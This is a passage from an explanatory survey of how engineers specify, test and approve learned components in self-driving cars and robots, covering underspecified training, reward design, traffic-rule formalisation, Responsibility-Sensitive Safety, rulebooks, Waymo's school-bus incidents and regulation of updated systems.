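The human-tolerance requirement rules out a network that fails in frost that people can still see through. It covers only changes to single images, so it does not address new kinds of vehicle or flickering detections. The thresholds also differ between sets of images; on a second set with lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61. Because the requirement compares a network's performance before and after a change, an inaccurate network can meet it. The paper gives the example of a network that passes because it is right about one image in three both before and after the change.

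Temporal logic can cover what happens from one image to the next. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a version whose basic statements are about events, such as "the detector reports object x as a pedestrian". It allows statements about every object and refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate a formula at any moment from what it has recorded so far. One could write, for example:

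For every object x: if the detector now reports x as a pedestrian, it has never reported x as a vehicle.

Bensalem and colleagues applied their logic to two complex cases, which is evidence that people can write such specifications. But the formula about pedestrians applies only to objects that the detector reports as pedestrians. The Uber car's system did not violate it before the crash in Tempe, because the system never labelled the woman it hit as a pedestrian.

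*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses a related problem. Ordinary temporal logic needs variables such as distance and speed, but many learned systems work with long lists of numbers that have no agreed meaning. The paper calls writing specifications over these representations an open challenge and proposes a logic for doing so. With such a logic, people would not need to build a separate detector for each variable, but they would still need a way to check that a condition on those numbers means what they intended.

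A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies all of these conditions, because its output doesn't change with pixel changes, rain or frost, and it never labels a pedestrian as a vehicle. Engineers therefore have to combine partial specifications with an accuracy target, which again depends on labelled examples.

### Equal test scores, different networks

An accuracy target may not determine which network the engineers get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The pipeline returns one of these networks more or less arbitrarily, and the others might have behaved differently in use.

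Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs with the same program but different random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on pixelated ones.

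The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But two copies gave different answers for 51% of these photographs on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The copies made similar numbers of mistakes but on different images, so comparing average scores would miss most of the difference.

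D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that misleads every network. In one case of such a fault, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network that does well on such data will use the ink, because it predicts the label. Training is underspecified when the data favour neither of two cues. If every pedestrian in the training images has a visible head and visible legs, one copy of a network may learn to look for heads and another for legs. The copies behave differently only when one cue is hidden, such as when a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs.

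An underspecified environment is a gap in the description of the world, while underspecified training is a gap in what the data and the training objective select. Engineers can close either gap without closing the other. They might list pedestrians behind parked cars in the operational design domain, and state exactly how often they occur, but still get a network that detects pedestrians by their legs because the training images showed none behind parked cars. Underspecified training also differs from behaviour that varies from run to run. Each of the 50 copies can give the same answer to the same image every time, even though a newly trained copy may give a different one.

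*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same pattern in six copies of a speech recogniser that differ only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech like their training data. On a different collection of recordings, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on the familiar speech did worst. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence medical researchers need, given this variation, before claiming that one model beats another.

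The evidence for driving is more mixed. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) studies networks that plan a car's path by imitating human drivers. Copies trained from different random seeds reproduced recorded drives almost equally well, but their performance differed substantially when driving in a simulator, and they failed in different types of situation. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM model checker, reports significant variation between training runs, particularly in collision rates, and notes that most published results come from a single run. Its own learning curves average only two runs, too few to measure the variation well.

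Three copies of the driving planner in *CLOVER* (2026) had benchmark scores within 0.02 points of each other. This similarity does not rule out underspecification, because the scores come from the benchmark's fixed test scenes, where underspecified training also produces nearly equal scores. To learn whether the planners behave alike, someone would have to test them on unfamiliar roads.

A partial specification doesn't define the task, but engineers can use it to choose between networks with equal scores. If the 50 copies' scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best copy should be about 5 points above the average, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the copies' scores on different kinds of damage were only weakly related, so choosing the best copy for pixelation would not reliably help with motion blur.

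### When the score favours the wrong behaviour

Some components learn by trial and error instead, through reinforcement learning. Engineers write a reward function that scores each run, and a training program adjusts the network to raise the average score. The reward function is then the specification. It doesn't leave the kind of gaps that labelled images leave, because it scores every run, but it may give the highest score to the wrong behaviour.

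Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for every metre it covers in a shift and loses a fixed number of points for a collision. The table shows the average score for three ways of behaving, under three sizes of penalty.

| Behaviour | Distance | Chance of a collision | Penalty 1,000 | Penalty 10,000 | Penalty 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,500 m | 20% | 1,300 | −500 | −198,500 |
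| Careful | 900 m | 0.1% | 899 | 890 | −100 |
| Parked | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The engineers want the careful robot, which training favours at any penalty between about 3,000 and 900,000. With a penalty of 1,000, training favours a robot that collides in one shift out of five, and with a penalty of a million it favours one that never leaves its dock. To work out the right range, the engineers need to know the chances of a collision, which depend on how crowded the pavements are.

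The same mismatch can occur with any written objective. The planners in *Sequence of Expert* are trained to reduce the difference between their output and what human drivers did, but their developers want them to drive well. The versions that drove best in the simulator often came from before the end of training. Some of this may be luck, since driving scores fluctuated throughout training and the one final version was competing with many earlier ones. Even so, it would be unwise to choose a planner only by its score on the written objective.

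Testing a network against its own reward function cannot reveal such a mismatch. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) tested a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Training penalised the network if the cart moved more than 2.4 metres or the pole leaned more than 12 degrees, and the researchers searched for failures using slightly modified limits. In 1,000 trials with different poles and starting positions, the network failed to meet this written objective 38 times. If the owner had also wanted the cart to move gently, no trial would have counted violent shaking within the limits as a failure.

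Seshia and colleagues point out that verification researchers usually write objectives as yes-or-no conditions, while machine-learning researchers write them as costs or rewards. They suggest that both groups use logics that give each run a score. Engineers could then train and test with the same formula, but someone would still have to check that the formula expresses what people want.

### Specifying only the whole system

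Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers specify only the whole car, in which case they may not need to define "detect pedestrians". Seshia and colleagues think an inexact "likely specification" could be enough for the learned component, perhaps one that a program infers from recorded behaviour.

This works well for the four hard cases. A car that must keep a minimum distance from any object has to avoid the person in the bear costume and the cyclist who has got off to walk, however its detector classifies them. A poster or a reflection matters only if the car brakes for it needlessly, and a requirement about needless braking can cover that without mentioning posters.

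It can be unclear whether something counts as an "object", such as a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. In a simulator, whoever built the scene has already listed the objects. On a street, the car has to check its distance from objects with its own sensors, so if its detector misses an object, the check may miss it too.

*VERIFAI*, by Dreossi and colleagues, presents a toolkit that applies the idea in simulators. In one test, a car has to drive around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones without coming too close to the cones. A network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lane when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The toolkit varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. This showed that the network misses the cones if the vehicle behind them is orange, so the car changes lane too late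 and crashes. The researchers found this fault without defining what a cone looks like, which is good evidence that requirements on the whole system can expose errors in perception.

After a failed test, however, engineers need to know what to change, and the requirement doesn't specify what the network should have done. It could have reported the cones, or reported the orange vehicle as an obstacle. The controller could have slowed down when the network found nothing on a blocked road, or the car could have been travelling more slowly from the start. Any of these might have prevented the crash. But whoever retrains the network needs a label for this image, and a company that supplied the network needs to know whether it broke its contract. A project description published by Imperial College London calls this "the problem of the missing spec" and explains that, without a clear specification,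 engineers have trouble identifying which component is responsible.

Seshia and colleagues suggest using counterfactual reasoning to locate the fault. In the simulator, engineers could replace the network's estimate with the true distance to the cones and run the test again. If the car gets past safely, the network's error was a cause of the crash. But the car might also get past safely if they kept the faulty estimate and reduced the speed. Such experiments identify changes that would have helped, but the engineers still have to decide which component should have compensated for the others' errors.

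For the taxiing aircraft, researchers made that decision by fixing the controller and calculating what it needed from the network. This method requires a model of everything except the network. A company that sells the same detector to several carmakers has no single controller to start from, so it still has to write a specification for the detector.

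## Vague and conflicting rules of conduct

A carmaker that specifies only the car as a whole still has to state how it should behave in traffic. Traffic law is an obvious place to start, but it is written for people. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have begun to overtake to "move back to the left as soon as you can", then adds "do not cut in", but gives no distance. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that driving lessons consist largely of explaining such special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way. A program has had no such lessons, so its specification has to include what an instructor would have explained.

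Aviation has the same difficulty. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise all 15,000 words of the Rules of the Air, and the three passages that researchers translated into logic suggest why. The first forbids aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an airfield without permission, which is easy to formalise as □ (taxiing there → permission). The second requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is "danger of collision", so somebody has to decide how close and how fast counts as danger. The third requires an aircraft "in the vicinity of an aerodrome" to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, but doesn't define the vicinity. Other aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and Sogokon and colleagues doubt that anyone can formalise those at present.

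### Vagueness, ambiguity, exceptions and conflict

A rule is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Pulling in 2 metres ahead of another car on a motorway is cutting in, and pulling in 200 metres ahead is not, but Rule 163 doesn't set a boundary between them. Engineers can make a vague rule precise by choosing a number, and they must do this whether a person or a language model translates the rule into logic. The choice isn't purely technical. Rule 163 also requires drivers to leave space for cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and the research project Driverless Futures argued that choosing that distance could be neither objective nor free of value judgments. It made this argument in response to an official consultation on self-driving cars that closed in February 2019. The Scottish Law Commission has published an analysis of the responses.

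An ambiguous rule has two or more meanings. For example, "Stay on the correct side of the road" may apply to the whole car or only to its centre. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) programmed both readings and used them to judge pairs of possible routes through the same traffic. The choice of reading changed the preferred route in 69 pairs.

Many rules have exceptions, some of them unwritten. *Automated Vehicles*, a consultation paper summary by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, gives driving on the pavement as an example. The Road Traffic Act 1988 bans it except to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. The Highway Act 1835, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar ban without the exception. For speeding, the exception comes from enforcement. Police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by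 at least 10% plus 2 miles per hour, which means 35 or more in a 30 zone. Respondents disagreed over whether self-driving cars should have this tolerance, and one predicted that manufacturers would treat 35 as the new limit.

Rules conflict when no action satisfies all of them. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The collision rule requires them to turn right, but the aerodrome rule requires them to turn left unless "told otherwise", which may include an instruction in another rule. A pilot would turn right, because avoiding a collision matters more, but neither passage includes this priority.

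Even when a rule has none of these defects, whether a car follows it may depend on how other people react. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not pull out if doing so would make another driver slow down, but a nervous driver may brake for a car that pulls out a long way ahead. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that engineers can't specify the right behaviour here without making an assumption about how other drivers react, and that the car may be unsafe if that assumption is false.

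The Law Commissions conclude that a "digital highway code" with a precise rule for every instance is impossible, because nobody can predict every future situation. This is a good argument against a complete code, but it doesn't rule out precise rules for particular situations. For example, Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers formalised German rules on overtaking. The law requires that the overtaking driver endanger nobody behind, and the researchers had to define "endangered" precisely before a theorem prover could work with it.

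### A safe following distance

The best-known attempt to make a vague driving rule precise is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They reduce it to five rules for drivers:

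1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the rule about the car ahead, they calculate how much distance is enough. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The rear car needs a distance of at least:

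d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

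| Term | Meaning | b = 4 m/s² | b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers while responding | 10 m | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance because it accelerates | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)²/2b | Its braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| −w²/2B | Minus the front car's braking distance | −25 m | −25 m |
| d | Safe distance | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. The front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

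The formula covers one episode of braking. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues specify a "proper response". When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. It may not set off while the distance is unsafe. Every unsafe period therefore begins at a distance that was just sufficient and ends without a collision, so by induction the rear car never hits the front car. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

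*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other in one lane. Cars heading towards each other both have to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the figures above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that distance is about 131 metres.

Using the formula, one could also say that an overtaking car "cuts in" if it leaves the car behind less than the safe distance. If the overtaking car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car behind at 20, that distance is about 26 metres when b is 4.

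The formula is exact, but engineers choose its constants, and B is an assumption about how hard other people will brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car that left a gap of 40.4 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² may hit it at about 23 km/h. Engineers could choose a larger B to be safer. If they allow for infinitely hard braking, the last term disappears and the required distance grows to 65 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally.

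The choice of b matters just as much. If cars 4.5 metres long all kept exactly the safe distance at 20 metres per second, one lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour when b is 4 and 2,700 when it is 6. But a car that relies on 6 will not stop in time on a road where it can brake at only 4. RSS replaces the vague word "reasonable" with a few constants that people can measure and argue about, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads.

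### Blame and harm

Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS ensures only that a car doesn't cause an accident, not that no accident happens. A self-driving car could satisfy the following-distance rule and still be hit from behind, or hit a car that braked unusually hard, and people could be injured even though the self-driving car wasn't to blame.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can be guaranteed to avoid accidents. On a motorway with cars ahead, behind and on both sides, nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They also argue that there would be no accidents if everybody met the assumptions and responded properly. That is true of their model, but it offers little reassurance on streets where some drivers are drunk.

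Their better reply is that RSS also requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. This applies whoever is at fault, so having right of way does not excuse a car for hitting a jaywalker it could have avoided safely. The rule is harder to check than a following distance, because an investigator has to work out which manoeuvres were available and what each would have led to. The criticism therefore holds for the distance formula but not for RSS as a whole.

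The same issue arises in law. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether a car could be programmed never to swerve onto the pavement, even to avoid someone who runs into the road. Such a car would only brake, to avoid endangering innocent passers-by for the sake of a person at fault. But a United Nations resolution calls for automated vehicles to try to tolerate other people's errors safely, which requires more than following the rules.

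A car that swerves onto an empty pavement to avoid a child follows the last of the RSS rules but breaks the Highway Act 1835. Engineers who want to settle such conflicts in advance have to decide which rules matter more.

### Rulebooks with priorities

In this field, a rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function that gives each outcome a number, which is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule and larger for worse violations. One rule may outrank another, two may rank equally, or two may be incomparable, meaning that nobody has decided how they rank against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules.

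The ranking of rules then determines a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranking rule less. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Swerving was worse under the lane-keeping rule but better under the higher-ranking rule against hitting people, so a rulebook would rank swerving above staying in the lane. If the only conflict is between incomparable rules, the rulebook does not rank the outcomes and the choice is left to the implementer.

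The usual alternative to a strict ranking of rules is to give each violation a weight and add up the weights, but then enough small discomforts could outweigh a collision. A strict ranking prevents this, but it means that the slightest improvement on a high-ranking rule justifies any sacrifice on the lower ones.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a planner that ranks its rules. If it finds no route that satisfies all of them, it relaxes the lowest-ranking ones first and tries again. A technical reference that Singapore published in 2019 also sets priorities, with safety first and traffic flow second, and covers when a car may cross double white lines to pass an illegally parked vehicle.

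Chang and colleagues tested a ranking of driving rules against people's judgments. They formalised 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, because the individual rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. Rules that directly protect people from collisions came first, followed by keeping to the road and to the correct side of it. Rules such as keeping clear of other road users came next, and progress and comfort came last. The test used a public data set of 92 traffic scenarios, in which people had compared pairs of possible routes.

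| Method | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| One ranking for all scenarios | 80.9% |
| A statistical model trained on such preferences (random forest) | 82.3% |
| The best ranking found for each scenario | 86.0% |

The median annotator agreed with the group's preference about 84% of the time, so 81% is a good result for a ranking that was not fitted to the data. The 86% is the best score that any permitted order of the groups could reach on these judgments, rather than a prediction for new ones. Even the best order would contradict about one judgment in seven. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the rules themselves, since applying "correct side of the road" only to the car's centre lowered agreement from 81% to 79%.

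In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured a lane change to keep clear of them. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre could confuse everyone. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations the car causes from those that others cause, which returns to the idea of responsibility in RSS.

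Other recent rulebooks show how much depends on the way individual rules are defined, beyond how they are ranked. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for a planner, many with numerical thresholds. But the rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no run can violate, so a planner could score well without ever signalling correctly. Two other rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded expert's route, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement.

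*DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between traffic rules, uses a fixed list of nine priorities. Pedestrians' lives come first, and people directing traffic outrank traffic lights, so a car should follow a police officer who waves it through a red light. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it follows this list, so a high score shows that a system can apply the priorities but not that the priorities are right.

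Some engineers avoid a ranking. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) treats safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that all apply at once. This is reasonable when some action satisfies all four, but the car still needs a way to choose when none does.

### The crowded market square

Suppose a car has to cross a market square full of shoppers, who constantly walk within a metre of it. It has three rules: never touch anyone, keep at least a metre from people while moving, and get across the square.

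| Behaviour | Touches someone | Closest distance while moving | Gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the square to clear | No | At least 1 m | Not until the market closes |
| Creeps forward | No | 0.3 m | Yes |
| Pushes through | Yes | 0 | Yes |

If keeping a metre away outranks getting across, the car waits. Ranked rules often have this effect. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a simulated car stops behind a stationary vehicle instead of changing lane, because the lane rule ranks above the minimum speed rule. The problem predates rulebooks. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a robotic vehicle stuck behind a lorry that is unloading, where a human driver might slowly go round it on the pavement. French law forbids this "except in case of absolute emergency", which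 would hardly cover an unloading lorry.

If getting across the market outranks keeping a metre away from people, the car creeps forward as intended. But on an ordinary street, the same ranking would let it pass within a metre of a child on the kerb to save a second. The engineers could use a different ranking for each setting, as Chang and colleagues propose, provided the car can reliably tell a market from an ordinary street.

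Changing the distance rule may work better than changing its rank. At half a metre per second, with a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car stops within about 28 centimetres. A rule requiring the car to always be able to stop before reaching anyone would let it creep forward, but would still require far more room at 50 km/h. The engineers would have to make assumptions about how suddenly people move, but they would no longer have to choose between keeping the car clear of people and letting it move through this crowd.

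The car still gets stuck if the shoppers refuse to move. The question in the consultation was whether a car might ever "edge through" pedestrians if somebody who didn't move faced some chance of injury. In his response, the researcher Charles Fox argued from game theory that people will learn to take priority over a perfectly safe car every time, so it can't make progress without a small but credible threat. Of 125 respondents, about 60 strongly opposed edging through and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Several worried about people who are blind, deaf or unable to move quickly.

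Fox's proposal is hard to fit into a strict ranking, because moving in a crowd always carries some chance of contact. If avoiding any increase in that chance outranks progress, the car never moves. The software company FiveAI suggested that a digital code could instead set a maximum risk of harming a pedestrian. That would let the car move, but many of the respondents would not accept any chance of injury.

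The hardest version is an example from the consultation paper, in which a crowd stands around an injured person on the ground. The distances, speeds and blocked route could be the same as among shoppers, yet creeping forward would be wrong. The car would violate the three rules in the same way in both scenes, so no ranking of the rules can distinguish them. The specification needs another variable for why the people are standing there, and the car needs a way to recognise it. The Freight Transport Association suggested edging forward only among people who are walking. This would protect the injured person, but it would also stop the car behind shoppers who are standing still.

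*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about a slow passenger cart. Respondents mostly expected the cart to follow the flow of pedestrians without disturbing them, and would not necessarily clear a path for it. This norm can work if the crowd is going the same way as the cart. Many respondents to the consultation wanted a person on board to take over. For a car with nobody on board, the simplest solution may be to exclude market squares from its operational design domain.

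Recent results on rankings don't resolve the case of the square, which is difficult because of the progress rule. Chang and colleagues had to leave progress out of their comparison with human judgments because of limits in the data, and *DriveCombo*'s nine priorities don't include it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

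The form's field for the cause is blank, but its description of the defect explains what happened. Waymo's software has features to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict others' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

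The recall involved both a prediction error and a wrong priority between two rules, "stay put" and "don't get in the way". The old software gave moving out of the way priority over waiting for the bus, which the new software corrects. According to the description, inaccurate predictions were also a cause, because cars wrongly predicted that they were in the way. Fixing either fault would have prevented the harm. The law itself contained no conflict, since a car that waits for a stopped school bus is doing what the bus's signals require.

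As with the closed-lane recall, outsiders can't tell whether the wrong priority came from the written specification or from software that failed to follow it. Either way, the rule was not difficult to write. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company had updated all the cars by November 17.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined.

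NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different mechanism. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this preliminary account on March 3.

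On these facts, changing the priority between the two rules would not have helped, because the rule about stopped school buses no longer applied once the car had accepted the assistant's answer. The design relied on the environment assumption that remote assistants answer such questions correctly. The car had no effective check on that assumption, although the flashing lights and stop arms were in front of its cameras.

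## Specifications for systems that change after approval

An approval applies to one version of a system, in known surroundings, judged against the requirements at the time. All of these can change while the system is in service, so an approval can go out of date. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a software update.

### What each change invalidates

Suppose a city approves a delivery robot for its pavements. The engineers have argued that the requirement R will be met if their environment assumptions E hold and the robot meets its specification S, and they have tested that the robot meets S.

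| Change | Example | What is no longer reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The environment drifts | Electric scooters become common on pavements | E, which assumed that nobody approaches faster than a runner |
| The requirement changes | The city wants robots to leave room for wheelchairs | The deduction, because E and S may not lead to the new R |
| Developers release a new model | A retrained detector replaces the old one | The evidence that the robot meets S |
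| The system learns in use | The robot adjusts its route planner after every delivery | The same evidence, after every delivery |

The environment can drift even if nothing new appears in it. The National Academies explain that training tends to reduce mistakes on common cases even when this increases mistakes on rare ones. If the rare cases become more common, the overall error rate rises.

A requirement can also change without anybody editing it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on approving fully automated vehicles, defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If better emergency brakes make manually driven cars safer, an automated car that hasn't changed could become unreasonably risky. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a mobility device for children with disabilities that has to adjust its help as a child's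 skills develop. They add that developers may have to change the behaviour of a safe system if people lose trust in it.

A new model does not change a written specification. But if the training data are the specification, as the National Academies hold, new data amount to a new specification, and nobody can find the differences by reading through it.

When a system learns in use, nobody can test the changed version before it acts. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may soon behave differently, and the people they meet influence what they learn. For example, a robot may learn that pedestrians step aside if it keeps going, and so stop giving way.

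### Why approval before operation fits badly

Most conventional processes assume that engineers can state the requirements completely and precisely before a system goes into operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe existing standards as moving from requirements through design and implementation to testing and deployment. They argue that this approach prevents the use of promising systems, such as drones with learned flight control, and call for certification that continues at runtime. Zheng and colleagues also consider a snapshot taken before deployment a poor basis for certifying systems that change.

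Manufacturers also update conventional software after approval, and UN Regulation No. 156 covers such updates for vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle rules, the guidance on this regulation includes how to assess whether an update affects a registered vehicle's compliance. With hand-written code, an engineer can often trace a changed line to the requirements it serves and retest those. But retraining can alter all of a network's numerical settings, so the engineer can't tell from the change which behaviour to retest.

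### Limits agreed in advance

One proposal is an approved envelope of change, a set of changes that the authority accepts in advance. For the delivery robot, the city might let the company replace the detector without a new approval on four conditions: the top speed stays at 6 km/h, the operational design domain stays the same, the hand-written emergency stop is unchanged, and the new detector misses no more people than the old one on test images that the company has never seen. Any other change would need a new approval.

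Contracts between components could provide such limits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers who update a learned component do not need to verify the whole system again if the new component satisfies the same contracts and its outputs keep the same meaning. However, it is difficult to write contracts that cover everything other components rely on. Suppose a runtime monitor stops the robot when the detector's confidence falls below 60%, because the old detector was often wrong below that level. A new detector may be more accurate but also more confident when it is wrong. It would pass an accuracy test, but the monitor would stop the robot too rarely.

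To track such dependencies, Zheng and colleagues propose "continuous assurance cases", which link every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. When an assumption fails, engineers can see which claims they must re-establish. For example, a distribution shift may invalidate the tests that support a monitor's threshold before it makes the system unsafe.

An envelope can even allow learning in use if a fixed monitor and a simple fallback controller enforce the limits. This works for a limit on speed, which the robot can measure without its learned components. It works much less well for a pedestrian detector that learns in use, because the robot may have no better way to tell whether a person is there.

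In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a looser arrangement for road vehicles, called an "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, regulation would cover how a company manages data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in operation. It would not require AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that release software often. However, an audit of a company's procedures is only indirect evidence about any particular model, because a company with good procedures can still release a bad update.

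### Comparing specifications by meaning

Anyone judging a change also needs to know what has changed in the specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect that it will not be enough to compare the text of two versions of a specification, as programmers do with code, or to compare scores, as developers do with AI models. They call for methods that compare what the versions mean.

For specifications in temporal logic, this has an exact definition. Each version allows a set of traces, so the comparison consists of two searches:

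- Find a trace that satisfies the new version and violates the old one. *The system may now do something that it was not allowed to do before.*
- Find a trace that satisfies the old version and violates the new one. *The system may no longer do something that it was allowed to do before.*

If neither search can succeed, the two versions mean the same thing. Suppose an engineer changes □ (stop signal → ◇[0,2] stopped) to □ (stop signal → ◇[0,3] stopped). Only one character differs, but the first search finds a case where the car takes two and a half seconds to stop. If the engineer instead rewrites the old formula as "there is never a stop signal without a stop within two seconds", almost all the text changes, but neither search finds anything.

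A new component can safely replace an old one if its contract assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose the old detector needs visibility of at least 100 metres and locates people to within half a metre, while the new one needs at least 150 metres and locates them to within 30 centimetres. The new detector is more accurate, but it guarantees nothing when visibility is between 100 and 150 metres, so the engineers have to examine those conditions again or remove them from the robot's domain.

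A solver such as Z3 could run the same two searches on successive versions of an operational design domain written as logical formulas. Engineers can't make this comparison when the specification is a set of training images, because the images don't determine which behaviours are allowed. They must instead compare the trained networks on test cases, and they may not have a test case for the behaviour that changed.

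### What the standards require

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which concerns the approval of vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30 and will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

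The rules centre on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft technical regulation set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no technology. Instead, manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life and have to keep monitoring the product after deployment. A manufacturer would therefore justify a learned component in the safety case, like any other part.

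Governments are discussing whether that is enough. In October 2026 Japan raised the question of special requirements for "end-to-end" systems, in which one model performs the whole driving task. Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. The United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements. The UN working group has also left "system updates and thresholds", among other subjects, for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's work programme, on the same site, shows that it plans to submit its final amendments by January 2029.

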